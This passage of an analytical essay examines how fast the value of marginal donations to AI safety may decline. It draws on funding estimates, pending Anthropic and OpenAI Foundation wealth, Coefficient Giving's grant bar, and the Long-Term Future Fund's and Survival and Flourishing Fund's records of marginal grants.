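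#### Companies, governments and politics

AI companies pay for safety research too. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates what it would cost to run the safety teams of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Conjecture as charities. It multiplies guesses about team size by typical salaries, then doubles the result to cover other costs. This gives $32 million a year, with a range of $19–54 million. Adding the $32 million to the three funds' 2023 grants would raise the total by 40%.

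That estimate is now badly out of date, and it is unclear what a new one should include. Zach Stein-Perlman, who researches priorities for longtermist philanthropy, noted OpenAI's claim that monitoring its models used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, and was puzzled that the company could be spending so much. If such monitoring counts as AI safety spending, companies may easily outspend every philanthropist. But it hardly reduces donors' opportunities, because no charity was going to monitor OpenAI's internal systems. Company research teams affect donors more, because they hire the people whom grantees would like to hire.

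Government money arrives in large and irregular amounts. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on AI models, which was more than the three main funds gave that year. A total that included it would jump in 2023 and might then appear to fall. The US National Science Foundation announced $20 million for safety research over two years, but $5 million of that came from Open Philanthropy, so adding the two funders' figures would count that $5 million twice. For academic research outside these programmes, the overview suggests about $1 million a year as a cautious guess and $64 million as an upper bound. The difference depends mostly on whether work on related topics, such as making models more robust, counts as AI safety.

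The two informal estimates for 2026 cover only nonprofits, so they omit political giving, which could become large. Carol N expects candidates and their supporters to spend $20 billion on the 2026 American elections and recommends elections as a place where AI safety donors could spend much more. A donor who switched from charities to campaigns would lower the measured total even if she gave just as much.

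#### Dollars and people

Headcount would be a useful check on the dollar figures, but there is little evidence. The same overview gives a guess of 25 to 95 safety staff across the four companies, and notes that over 200 researchers list AI safety as an interest on Google Scholar. According to Coefficient Giving, MATS, a research training programme, had five fellows in its first cohort and now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 fellows each. This growth shows that the supply of new researchers has increased enormously, but it is weak evidence of the field's size, because many of them would have entered the field without MATS.

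Funding has probably grown faster than the number of researchers. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to ask for more computing power and to raise salaries to compete for talent. If funding doubles while the cost of employing a researcher rises by a quarter, the field can employ only 60% more researchers. A donor who applied a slope that measures returns to researchers to the growth in dollars would then overestimate the decline. With a slope of 1, for example, the estimated decline would be 50% based on the growth in dollars, but 37.5% based on the growth in researchers.

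Grantmakers are a small part of the headcount but may limit how much the rest can grow. The bulletin lists 70 AI safety staff at Coefficient Giving and 13 at Longview. At $1 billion a year, Coefficient Giving would be granting about $14 million per staff member. It says that staff time is the main thing that keeps it from doing more, so funding in 2027 may depend as much on hiring as on donors' wealth.

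### Money that donors have promised but not yet given

Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, which were worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to an Associated Press story carried by KSL. The company also plans to set aside 5% of its shares for a public benefit fund, which would be worth about another $75 billion. Many of its 5,300 employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027.

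These sums rise and fall with Anthropic's share price. In early 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the founders' pledge at $37.8 billion. The pledge has since tripled in value without any new promise, and a fall in the share price could reverse that just as quickly.

Only a fraction is likely to reach AI safety. The mid-2026 estimator guessed that the founders own 10% of Anthropic and will spend 17% of that on good AI safety work, which comes to about $25 billion at the listing price. Including employees and outside investors brings the total to about 7% of the company, or $105 billion. The estimator called these quick guesses and told readers not to defer to them. The spring estimate was almost $100 billion, though another informed person cited in it thought that only about $40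 billion would be available. Some of the investors' money is also not new to the field, since Coefficient Giving's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is the other main source. In 2025 it announced a $25 billion commitment to health and what it calls AI resilience. But it has promised only $1 billion across all its causes by the end of 2026, and by the summer it had made $130 million in grants. The *AI safety funder bulletin* guesses that $250 million will go to AI safety this year. That may be too high, because AI resilience includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as the safety of models. *$1 billion is not enough* argues that the foundation should spend tens of billions each year, many times the field's present budget, though one reply called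 its arguments "pretty handwavy".

#### From a pledge to a grant

A promised share goes through several stages before it pays anyone's salary. First, the owner must be free to sell it or give it away. She often transfers it to a donor-advised fund, an account that gives her the tax deduction immediately but lets her choose the charities later. Then she has to choose the charities, and they have to spend the money.

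Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, and the political theorist Rob Reich discussed the long delay at the donor-advised fund in a public conversation recorded in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* Berger thought that donors connected with Anthropic and OpenAI might have around $400 billion in philanthropic assets, and that giving away 10% of it a year was "not a crazy assumption". Reich replied that wealthy people in earlier booms had given only about 1–1.5% a year, and that donor-advised funds have no minimum payout, while private foundations must pay out 5%. Berger answered that donor-advised funds pay out around 20% a year on average. Reich accepted that this was roughly what the industry reports, but said that some accounts sit untouched, which an average doesn't show. He did think giving could be faster this time, because people who expect AI to transform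 the world within ten years have little reason to build a permanent foundation.

AI safety has already received one windfall that has been spent very slowly. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute received a cryptocurrency donation worth about $665 million on paper. A commenter on *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* supposed that it might yield $300 million in practice, spread over ten years, and so counted $30 million a year. Another reader thought even $30 million was far more than the institute would spend in 2024. Counting the full donation in the 2021 total would have made funding appear to rise enormously and then fall by the same amount.

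*AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) models how shares held by Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation become grants. In the main scenario, annual funding for AI safety, strictly defined, rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028 and then stays level. The field can use only $0.92 billion well in 2028, and its capacity catches up with annual funding in 2033. By then, about $20 billion has built up unspent.

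The author describes this as a scenario, not a forecast. The jump is sixteenfold partly because the model's main result counts only the two new sources and leaves out existing funders. If existing funders kept giving $1.5 billion a year, the total would rise from $1.9 billion to $8.3 billion, a factor of 4.4. The capacity limit also looks too low, because funders already expect to commit more than $0.92 billion in 2026. It could still be right if most of that money falls outside the strict definition or the field is using it badly.

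Carol N's prediction that philanthropic funding will outgrow AI investments depends on how quickly shareholders begin to give. Their giving is proportional to both the share price and the fraction of their holdings they give away each year. If the share price rises 50% and the fraction rises from 0.2% to 1%, their giving rises by a factor of 7.5. Most of that increase comes from the change in the fraction, about which there is almost no evidence.

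The range of possible growth is therefore very wide. Suppose $105 billion of Anthropic wealth is meant to go to AI safety eventually, and everyone else keeps giving $1.6 billion a year. If the owners of that wealth give away 1.25% (the middle of Reich's historical range) in their first full year, total funding will be 1.8 times as high as it is now. If they give 10%, it will be 7.6 times as high. Since employees cannot sell freely before spring 2027, that first full year is probably 2028.

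Part of this year's growth in funding is a response to the growth expected next year. Coefficient Giving says it is giving much more in 2026 partly because it expects a wave of new donors and wants organisations to be large enough to use their money when it comes. If the older funders slow down when the new ones start, funding will rise less steeply later.

The new money is also unlikely to spread evenly. Transformer suspects that little of it will go to groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns to stop the development of more powerful AI, or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that such AI could kill everyone. Funding for groups that AI company shareholders tend to avoid will probably grow more slowly than funding for the field as a whole, so donations to them should lose less of their value.

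## Reading large funders' bars over time

If a large funder published its bar every year, donors could calculate the decline rate directly. A fall from 100 to 80 units of good per $1 million would be a decline of 20%. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has never published a number for its AI safety bar, but its staff have often explained which way the bar was moving and why.

### An estimate of the last dollar

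Wiblin and Harris (2021), in *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, interviewed Cotra, a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, who estimated the cost-effectiveness of its last dollar at roughly $200 trillion per world saved. Open Philanthropy had considered spending billions of dollars to reduce the probability of catastrophe very slightly, and the estimate is that cost divided by the reduction in probability. At that rate, reducing the probability by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) would cost about $20 billion.

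The estimate was for biosecurity, not AI, and covered research and development that would help the world respond faster to any new pathogen. Open Philanthropy picked this work because the case for it seemed robust and it could absorb a lot of money. Its staff were already confident that global health could absorb the whole fortune, and they wanted to know whether work on the long-run future could too. A pessimistic estimate was enough for that. Cotra described the figure as conservative and thought that work on AI risk was more cost-effective at the time.

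The $20 billion is therefore a very loose upper bound on the price of a basis point, and so gives a lower bound on the value of the last dollar. People at the time put the combined wealth of effective altruist donors at around $50 billion, which would buy 2.5 basis points in total at this price. Counting only people alive today, the price comes to about $25,000 per life saved, several times what a good malaria charity needs.

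A loose bound is no use as the starting point of a trend. Comparing it with a 2026 guess about how many basis points $1 billion of AI safety work buys would set a cautious figure for one field against a best guess for another.

### How the bar rose when money disappeared

Open Philanthropy's bar was unusually low in early 2022 because it expected others to supply a great deal of money. According to *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024), it predicted that the Future Fund, which was set up by Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX and supported many of the same organisations, would eventually give tens of billions of dollars to reduce catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy helped to buy Wytham Abbey, a large event venue near Oxford, during this period. It later asked the owner to sell the building, and Berger wrote that the grant would not have met the bar that applied after FTX collapsed.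 He didn't think this alone made the grant a mistake, because in his view a funder that has no such regrets after expected funding halves wasn't spending aggressively enough before.

Open Philanthropy's assets also fell by about half during 2022, largely because Meta's share price dropped. After FTX went bankrupt in November, Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments to work it called longtermist, which covered AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community. *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”* (Karnofsky, 2023) explains how Open Philanthropy set a new bar.

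1. The head of each team ranked the grants that the team had made over the previous 18 months. Karnofsky merged the lists and added some grants by funders connected with FTX. The rankings combined rough estimates of impact with grantmakers' intuitions. Some large grants appeared in several pieces, since the first $1 million for a project might deserve a much higher rank than the next.
2. The staff worked out how much they could spend each year if the money for longtermist work had to last 20 to 50 years.
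3. They divided the ranked list into tiers and calculated the cost of funding everything down to each tier.
4. They decided, "with a heavy dose of intuition", to fund everything in tier 4 or better. They would fund tier 5 only in some circumstances, such as when a grant needed little investigation.

By dollar value, about 40% of Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants over those 18 months would have qualified for tier 4 or better, and about 70% for tier 5 or better. Karnofsky suggested 55% as a single estimate of the share that met the new bar.

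So the value of a marginal dollar rose in 2022, at least in the largest funder's judgement. Anyone who had projected a steady decline from 2021 would have got the direction wrong. Yearly spending would also have been a poor guide, because Open Philanthropy's bar rose even though it recommended over $650 million in grants to all causes in 2022, up from roughly $400 million in 2021. The bar depends on how much money a funder expects to have over many years, and that amount had fallen.

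### What the 55% figure measures

Suppose that past grants follow the Pareto distribution from the derivation of the formula, and that all of them met the old bar. If a share s of past spending meets the new bar, the bar has risen by a factor of s^(−η), where η is the slope. With s = 0.55, the bar has nearly doubled (1/0.55 ≈ 1.8) only if η is 1.

| Share of past spending that meets the new bar | Rise in the bar if η = 0.5 | If η = 1 | If η = 2 |
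|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2.0 times |
| 55% | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |
| 40% | 1.6 times | 2.5 times | 6.3 times |

We can't use the 55% figure to determine which column is right, because it measures money and the bar measures good per dollar. If a funder loses half its budget and its opportunities don't change, it has to drop half of its old grants, whether the dropped grants were almost as good as the rest or nearly worthless.

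The ranking was also rough. A commenter on Karnofsky's post counted about 142 grants in the period, so a few large ones could move the percentages. Another commenter guessed that grants at the bottom of tier 4 were hardly better than those at the top of tier 5. Some grants may have ranked low because they had turned out badly, which would make the rise in the bar look larger than it was.

Berger separately estimated how the loss of outside funding affected marginal cost-effectiveness. FTX's collapse had more than halved the funding that Open Philanthropy expected for catastrophic risks. The organisation assumes logarithmic returns where it lacks clear data, so it expected marginal cost-effectiveness to more than double. This estimate is compatible with the middle column of the table, but it isn't evidence for η = 1, because Berger assumed that value.

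He did give a reason to think the slope is steeper in catastrophic risks than in global health. Global health grants are clustered near the bar, so a small rise in the bar disqualifies many of them. Grants to reduce catastrophic risks are spread more widely above and below the bar, so a given budget cut moves it further. If he is right, the slope for AI safety is probably above the 0.375 that Open Philanthropy had used for GiveWell's charities.

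Open Philanthropy does express its global health bar as a number, which allows a crude check. That bar roughly doubled after the losses of 2022. If the longtermist bar also doubled, the 55% figure implies a slope of about 1.2, and the 40–70% range implies slopes from 0.8 to 1.9. The longtermist bar may well have risen further, because FTX had mainly funded longtermist work, and the slope would then be steeper. But this calculation assumes the two bars are linked, and Open Philanthropy only sometimes tried to equalise marginal returns across causes.

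### A constant bar with a growing budget

By March 2024 Open Philanthropy's assets had recovered about half of their losses, but Berger announced that it would keep the higher bar for catastrophic risks. He said it still aimed to roughly double its spending on them over the next few years, provided that it found enough good grants.

He thought this was possible because the supply of opportunities above the bar had been growing by around 50% a year. At that rate the supply would more than double in two years, so the budget could double without lowering the value of the marginal dollar. Preliminary signs suggested that this growth was slowing. If it stopped, Open Philanthropy would have to lower the bar or move money to other causes, and it hadn't decided which.

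The intended decline rate for those years was therefore zero, but the bar may not have matched the real opportunities. Spending on catastrophic risks rose more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the staff responsible for it only doubled. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, admitted that Open Philanthropy had expanded its support for technical AI safety too slowly. It had struggled to hire senior people, had been disappointed by its earlier technical grants, and was slow to notice that better AI models were making technical safety research more productive.

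An extra dollar for technical safety in 2024 was probably worth more than Open Philanthropy believed at the time. Open Philanthropy partly corrected this error when it more than tripled its technical giving in 2025, and some of the new money may have gone to grants as good as those of the year before.

Public statements from 2026 give mixed evidence on whether funders' bars are rising or falling. In its March letter, Coefficient Giving reported that Good Ventures was eager to give faster and that nearly all of Coefficient's own funds had larger budgets. It also planned to focus less on comparing marginal grants. Many of its best grants had been "deeply inframarginal", or far above the bar, and existed only because its staff had recruited a founder or helped to create an organisation. More work of this kind would raise the average value of its grants without necessarily changing the value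 of the marginal one.

Later in the year, Coefficient Giving wrote that most of the catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million it had ever made were from 2026. Its largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. It had also removed steps from its approval process, especially for grants clearly above its bar. This lets each grantmaker handle more money, but less checking could also let some weaker grants through. Coefficient Giving again gave no figure for the bar.

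The funder halved its bar for global health in 2026, the year it gave $1 billion to GiveWell. This reversed an earlier doubling and returned the bar to about its level before 2022. The AI safety bar may have followed a similar path, since most of the money for both comes from the same fortune. But the supply of AI safety projects has grown much faster, which would have helped keep that bar high.

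### Grants that the largest funder cannot make

In October 2025, Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) claimed that it could typically offer outside donors grants that were 2–5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. It gave four reasons:

- Good Ventures declines some outstanding grants, including some to conservative groups that work on AI policy.
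- Policy organisations benefit from donors who suit their politics or their country. A group that works on European policy, for example, is better off with European funders.
- A field with one dominant funder inherits that funder's blind spots.
- AI safety as a whole receives too little money for the size of the risk.

The last reason cannot explain the multiple, because if the whole field is short of money, Good Ventures' marginal grants are better too, and the ratio between the two kinds of grant need not change. The other three can, because they describe grants that Good Ventures will not make, cannot make, or has overlooked.

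Matching may account for part of the gap. Many organisations want Good Ventures to provide only a minority of their income, so a dollar from someone else can allow them to accept about one more dollar from Good Ventures. If Good Ventures' marginal grant does 1 unit of good per dollar and the organisation does 2, the outside dollar produces 2 units directly and 1 more by moving a Good Ventures dollar to the organisation, for a total of 3. In general, if the organisation does x units of good per dollar, an outside dollar produces 2x − 1. Organisations only 1.5–3 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grant would therefore produce the whole range of 2–5 times. Coefficient Giving doesn't explain how it calculated the range, so the range may or may not include this effect.

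The claim comes from an organisation that advises donors and was trying to attract more of them, and it published no calculation. The claim also compares two donors at one moment, so it gives no rate of decline.

A single rate of decline for the field may mislead a particular donor. Suppose a donor can find grants 3 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grant this year. Over the next year, Good Ventures' marginal grant loses 20% of its value, and new donors enter her niche, so her advantage shrinks from 3 times to 1.5 times. Relative to Good Ventures' marginal grant this year, the value of her dollar falls from 3 to 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, a decline of 60%. If nobody enters her niche and its opportunities stay the same, her dollar may not lose any value.

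#### Whether the gaps have closed

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, described such gaps in late 2024 after helping to recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. At the time, Good Ventures supplied more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety, but it had recently stopped funding several kinds of work. Todd guessed that many of the affected organisations had access to only about a quarter of the available money. He estimated that the bar they faced in the round he advised on was 1.5–3 times higher than the bar for others. The fund allocated over $19 million in that round, more than the $5–15 million it had originally planned, but good applicants were still underfunded.

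Todd listed other gaps too. Foundations cannot give to political campaigns. Many think tanks outside the United States don't want to seem influenced by an American funder. A large grantmaker with few staff can easily miss new projects that need less than $250,000, so small donors can fund these projects early and leave the larger grants to others. Todd expected the most pressing gaps to be better covered within a couple of years, which would make early gifts especially valuable. He was quite uncertain about this, and thought that large AI alignment projects might one day offer even better opportunities.

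The gaps were still there a year later, if Coefficient Giving's multiple of 2–5 was right. That range is higher than Todd's but not comparable with it, because Todd described the bar for whole categories of organisations, while Coefficient Giving described grants it had picked out for donors.

By mid-2026 far more money was available outside Good Ventures, mostly from Longview and Macroscopic. The *AI safety funder bulletin* also lists $6 million for Manifund, which lets selected individuals make grants, and $4 million for a new grant programme at BlueDot Impact, a charity that teaches courses on AI safety. Both amounts are small, but many of the projects that large funders miss are small too.

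One gap does seem to have narrowed. *A Qualitative Case for LTFF Filling Critical Ecosystem Gaps* argued that the Long-Term Future Fund was one of the few organisations that could do certain things, such as support technical researchers outside universities at an early stage. The fund's managers have since closed it, partly because they judged that other funders had filled the gap. Having other uses for their time may have influenced this judgement, but they also knew the applicants better than almost anyone.

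There is less sign of change in politics. At least one supporter of political giving complains that research charities have plenty of money while groups that lobby for laws are still short of it. Todd's expectation has come true for total funding, but not clearly for the neediest kinds of work.

Some gaps may persist because good projects are scarce, even when money is available. In late 2024 a member of Open Philanthropy's AI policy team said that millions of dollars were available for right-of-centre policy work but promising projects were scarce. A critic replied that Open Philanthropy didn't know many of the people who could do such work. If the grantmaker was right, returns in this niche will diminish steeply, because a donor who enters it will find one or two excellent grants and then little else. If the critic was right, a donor who knows other people could make good grants for longer.

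### What an optimising funder's bar reveals

Even a complete record of a funder's bar would have a problem as evidence. A funder that can give in any year compares giving now with saving, just as the donor with $1 million does. Let r be its expected return, h the hazard rate, m₀ this year's bar and m₁ next year's. The funder is indifferent between the two when

m₀ = (1 + r) × (1 − h) × m₁

If the funder expects next year's bar to be lower than this, it should give more now. Giving more lowers this year's bar and raises next year's, because less money is left for next year. The funder should keep shifting money this way until the equation holds. The bar is then multiplied each year by 1/((1 + r)(1 − h)).

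| Expected return | Hazard rate | Yearly change in the bar |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | Falls 5% |
| 5% | 5% | Hardly changes |
| 5% | 10% | Rises 6% |
| 20% | 10% | Falls 7% |
| 50% | 10% | Falls 26% |

The slope doesn't appear in this table. Two funders with identical opportunities and different expectations about investments will plan for very different changes in their bars. In the third row, a funder that fears it has little time left will spend heavily now, even on mediocre projects. If transformative AI doesn't arrive, the funder will have less money left and must be more selective.

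The slope determines how fast spending must grow to produce a given fall in the bar. With a 5% return, no hazard and unchanging opportunities, the funder's spending would grow by about 5% a year if η is 1, 10% if η is 0.5 and 2.5% if η is 2, assuming other donors' spending grows at the same rate. An observer could work out the slope from the bar, the field's spending and the change in opportunities together, but not from the bar alone.

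Unexpected changes in funding are more informative than planned ones. FTX's bankruptcy was close to a natural experiment because it reduced the money available for reasons unrelated to the quality of AI safety research. Open Philanthropy recorded only the share of grants that survived. If it had also estimated how much good its marginal grants did before and after the bankruptcy, we would have a fairly direct measure of how fast marginal cost-effectiveness declines.

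Karnofsky agreed that the ideal bar would be the estimated value of the last dollar, but he had seen several attempts to calculate this and didn't trust any of them enough to act on. His staff instead asked whether a given bar led to a reasonable rate of spending. With a real return of 5%, a funder can spend about 8% of its initial capital each year if the money has to last 20 years, or about 5.5% if it has to last 50. Karnofsky didn't consider this difference huge. But under logarithmic returns, if opportunities and other donors' giving stay the same relative to the funder's own, a funder that chose 20 years would have a bar 31% lower than one that chose 50.

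The staff also assumed that 30–50% of Open Philanthropy's money would go to longtermist work. Under the same assumptions, raising that share from 30% to 50% would lower the bar by 40%. Someone who saw only the lower bar might think the field had run out of good projects.

### Why real bars can move faster

If funders smooth their spending in this way, marginal cost-effectiveness should rarely fall much from one year to the next. When news spread that Anthropic's employees might soon give away billions, one reader of the essay on front-loading argued that large funders could have anticipated the money and given more in advance, so he would be surprised by a significant fall between 2025 and 2026.

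This argument holds only if funders can spend more whenever they want to, but Coefficient Giving is short of staff time. In 2023, a tier 5 grant could qualify if it took little time to investigate, so a quick grant could pass when an equally cost-effective but slower one failed. When staff are the main constraint, a funder may refuse grants that are more cost-effective than its last dollar. If it then hires many grantmakers, its bar may fall abruptly, even though no project has become less valuable.

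Berger also wanted a higher bar for grants that could look wasteful, because Wytham Abbey had become a symbol of extravagance and harmed people who had nothing to do with it. Good Ventures makes the final decision about its own money, whatever its advisers recommend. As other donors with their own preferences joined, Berger warned that it was increasingly wrong to think of Open Philanthropy as a single funder, so a change in its average bar may reflect a change in who is giving.

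The largest obstacle may be wealth that its owners cannot yet sell. In PierreChuzeville's main scenario, the shares of Anthropic's seven founders supply about 54% of the modelled funding, and both they and the OpenAI Foundation gain access to much of their wealth in 2028. They cannot give it sooner, however valuable a dollar is today, but other funders could give more now to compensate. Total funding in the scenario rises from $1.9 billion in 2027 to $8.3 billion in 2028, including $1.5 billion a year from existing funders. Under logarithmic returns, that increase lowers marginal cost-effectiveness by 77%. To remove the jump entirely, existing funders would have to give about $6.4 billion in 2027 and nothing in 2028. The $6.4 billion is four times the informal estimate of what all donors will give to AI safety nonprofits in 2026, and it is hard to see how the present number of grantmakers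 could spend it well.

If they brought forward only the $1.5 billion they had planned to give in 2028, funding would still double between the two years and marginal cost-effectiveness would halve. Even with no hazard, a funder would need a 100% return to justify saving through such a fall. The donor with $1 million in cash can take advantage of this by giving before the shareholders are able to sell, and she needs no new staff to do so.

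## Estimating the slope from marginal grants and informed judgement

We could estimate the slope more directly than by following a funder's bar if we kept the year and the applicants the same and changed only the budget. If we know which grants a fund would make with $1 million and which it would add with $5 million, we can judge how much better the first group is and calculate a slope from that.

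### What one fund would do with more money

In August 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund gave examples of what it would support over the next six months with each of five budgets, from $100,000 to $10 million. The fund's managers created these fictional examples by altering and blending real applications, which they picked at random from each part of their ranking.

With $1 million, the fund might pay a physics PhD student $7,500 to spend four months moving into AI safety. With $5 million, it might add $15,000 to translate a series of blog posts about the importance of this century into Spanish. With $10 million, it might give a student $2,000 to present a paper at a prestigious conference, even though the managers didn't think the research was especially impactful.

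Most readers will agree that the grants get worse as the budget rises, but to estimate the slope they would have to say by how much. The answers in the last column of this table are invented.

| Budget | Money that this group of grants would use | Middle of that range | Good per dollar (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | From $0.1 million to $1 million | $0.55 million | 100 |
| $5 million | From $1 million to $5 million | $3 million | 30 |
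| $10 million | From $7.5 million to $10 million | $8.75 million | 12 |

The middle of each range matters because the fund listed under each budget only the grants it could not have made with the next smaller budget. A typical grant from the $5 million group therefore represents a budget of about $3 million. Between the first two rows, funding rises by a factor of 5.5 and value falls by a factor of 3.3, so the slope is ln 3.3 / ln 5.5, or about 0.7. Between the last two rows, it is about 0.9. Using the headline budgets of $5 million and $10 million would give 1.3 for the second slope, and valuing the last group at 3 instead of 12 would give 2.2.

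The fund's own scores cannot replace these judgements, because the slope they imply depends on how scores convert to good per dollar. The managers matched a threshold of 2.5 to the $5 million budget and 2.0 to $7.5 million. If good per dollar were proportional to the score, the slope would be 0.55. If it were proportional to the score's distance above −5, the bottom of the scale, the slope would be 0.17. If each extra point meant ten times as much good per dollar, the slope would be 2.8. The managers scored applications to decide whether to fund them, so nobody knows which conversion is closest.

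The list is also unrealistic at both ends. With only $100,000, many of the managers would probably have left, and the rest would have spent their time referring applicants to other funders. With $10 million, the fund might have looked for better projects itself or reconsidered its policy against saving. The list doesn't account for better applications that more money might attract, so it probably exaggerates how fast the fund's returns would have diminished. It also leaves out most of what the managers knew about each applicant, which strongly influenced their real decisions.

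### Grants close to the bar

By November 2023 the fund could predict its income better and described its margin more narrowly. It published fictionalised versions of ten applications that had fallen just short of being funded. One was for $50,000 for an experienced software engineer to spend six months moving into technical safety work. Another was for $10,000 for a British think-tank fellow to hire an immigration lawyer and qualify for jobs in the US government.

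One of the managers added that grants just above the bar looked much the same, and that quality did not drop sharply there, though it had in the past. A slightly larger budget would therefore have bought almost as much good per dollar. This rules out a sudden drop at the bar, but not a steep, smooth decline. The managers could also make a marginal grant more cost-effective by offering less money. If an applicant does the same work for 80% of what she asked for, each dollar does 25% more good. The managers made such offers fairly regularly, but many applicants had other options that made a smaller grant unattractive.

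Donations then recovered and the bar came down. In *May 2023 to March 2024*, a report on the fund's grants, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) told donors to think of the ten near misses as grants that the fund would now narrowly accept.

In November 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund described nine more applications that it had narrowly accepted or rejected. They included $25,000 for an expert in international law to finish a book on catastrophic risks from AI, and $105,000 to develop standards for screening orders of synthetic DNA. The fund didn't say which of the nine it had accepted, and a reader asked.

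The applicants in the second list look more accomplished than those in the first, and their average request is larger ($63,000 compared with $47,000). This might mean that better people were applying, or only that the managers had started to describe applicants' achievements in more detail. The lists contain no common measure that would show which explanation is right.

The fund's managers did respond to other people's money in one subfield. After August 2023 they became stricter about grants for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's inner parts produce its behaviour. According to Zhang and colleagues, this work was less neglected because other funders and employers were now supporting it. The managers called the change mild to moderate. They evidently believed that outside money had made their own dollars less valuable there, but they didn't estimate how much.

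### Acceptance rates

A fund that raises its bar should accept fewer applications, other things being equal. Several of the Long-Term Future Fund's reports give the figures needed to check this. The earliest figures are in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* by Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund until 2023. A later report, *April 2023* by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), covers the sixteen months from January 2022.

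| Period | Share of all applications funded | Share after removing quick rejections |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 16% (34 of 211) | |
| March 2022 to March 2023 | 30% (263 of 878) | |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | 37% | 50% |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 19% (159 of 825) | 24% |

The Long-Term Future Fund became much more selective in 2023, but acceptance rates depend on who applies at least as much as on the bar. If applicants had been equally good throughout, the drop from 50% to 24% would mean that about half of the applications the fund used to accept no longer qualified. But applications had grown from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023, and one manager thought that more of them were spam. The same manager said that the FTX Future Fund accepted only about 4% of its applications in 2022, although its bar was, if anything, substantially lower. The Long-Term Future Fund's rate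 was lowest in 2020, well before the shortage of money.

Bergal and her colleagues made a better comparison by applying the threshold that the fund adopted in late 2022 to grants it had made earlier that year. The new threshold would have excluded 28% of them, assuming the fund's scores were consistent. This fits the August 2023 list quite well, since raising the threshold from 2.0 to 2.5 there cut the six-month budget by a third, from $7.5 million to $5 million. Both figures show how much grantmaking lies between two scores but, like Karnofsky's 55%, they don't show how much better the remaining grants were.

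The fund appears not to have published an acceptance rate for any later period. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, may fill the gap. EA Funds has promised quarterly reports with figures on the size, subject and impact of its grants, and expects to publish the first by the end of 2026. Giving What We Can plans to evaluate the new fund in early 2027, which would give donors an outside opinion.

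### Curves that evaluators draw

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has asked its evaluators for something very close to a slope. Its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) explains that each evaluator specified a marginal utility function for every application, a curve showing how much good each further dollar to that applicant would do. The evaluators revised their curves as they talked to one another. The funder drew similar curves to decide how much money to entrust to each evaluator, and software simulated the resulting grants.

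An evaluator from an earlier round, which distributed $9.6 million, described the process. For each applicant, he chose the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the shape of the curve in between, which was a straight line by default. The software then spent each evaluator's share in steps of $1,000, always on whatever that evaluator valued most at the margin. The evaluators also drew a curve for an imaginary organisation called "hold", which represented keeping the money for future rounds. Each evaluator's curves therefore show both how fast they thought marginal value would fall and how they weighed giving now against giving later.

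To get a slope from such curves, we add up how much each applicant would receive at a given bar. Suppose an evaluator draws straight lines for three charities.

| | Value of first dollar | Most it could use | Receives if the bar is 3 | Receives if the bar is 2 | Receives if the bar is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity A | 10 | $1 million | $0.7 million | $0.8 million | $0.9 million |
| Charity B | 5 | $2 million | $0.8 million | $1.2 million | $1.6 million |
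| Charity C | 4 | $4 million | $1.0 million | $2.0 million | $3.0 million |
| Total | | | $2.5 million | $4.0 million | $5.5 million |

When the total rises from $2.5 million to $4 million, the value of an extra dollar falls from 3 to 2, which implies a slope of about 0.9. When it rises from $4 million to $5.5 million, the value falls from 2 to 1, which implies a slope of 2.2. The slope steepens because a straight line reaches zero. For a single charity with a straight line, the slope is a third when the charity has received a quarter of what it could use, 1 when it has received half, and 3 when it has received three quarters. Evaluators who accept the default shape are therefore committed to these slopes, whether or not they believe them.

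Applicants can influence the curves too. The same evaluator advised them to ask for a lot of money, because a higher limit flattens the line. If a charity has $200,000 and the evaluator thinks it could use $400,000, the slope is 1. If it persuades him that it could use $800,000, the slope falls to 1/3, even though its next project is the same.

His account also suggests that one evaluator's curve is steeper than the field's. Any one evaluator given the whole $9.6 million would have returned a substantial part of it, because none of them found enough applicants they considered worthwhile. Together they spent nearly all of it, because they favoured different organisations. A donor who asks only one expert may therefore overestimate how fast returns diminish. But evaluators who disagree may each be wrong about their favourites, in which case their pooled list overstates the number of worthwhile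 applicants.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes its grants, but seems never to have published the curves. Newer data may be less useful. Much of the Long-Term Future Fund's remaining money will go through Lightcone Commons, a funding round expected to distribute $15–25 million at first and then repeat about every three months. It uses the same general procedure as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF* says that evaluators submit projects in order of priority. A ranking shows which of two projects an evaluator prefers, but not whether he thinks it is 10% better or ten times better.

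### What informed people guess

A few people have stated how fast they think returns diminish. If someone guesses that doubling the funding divides the value of an extra dollar by d, that implies a slope of log₂ d.

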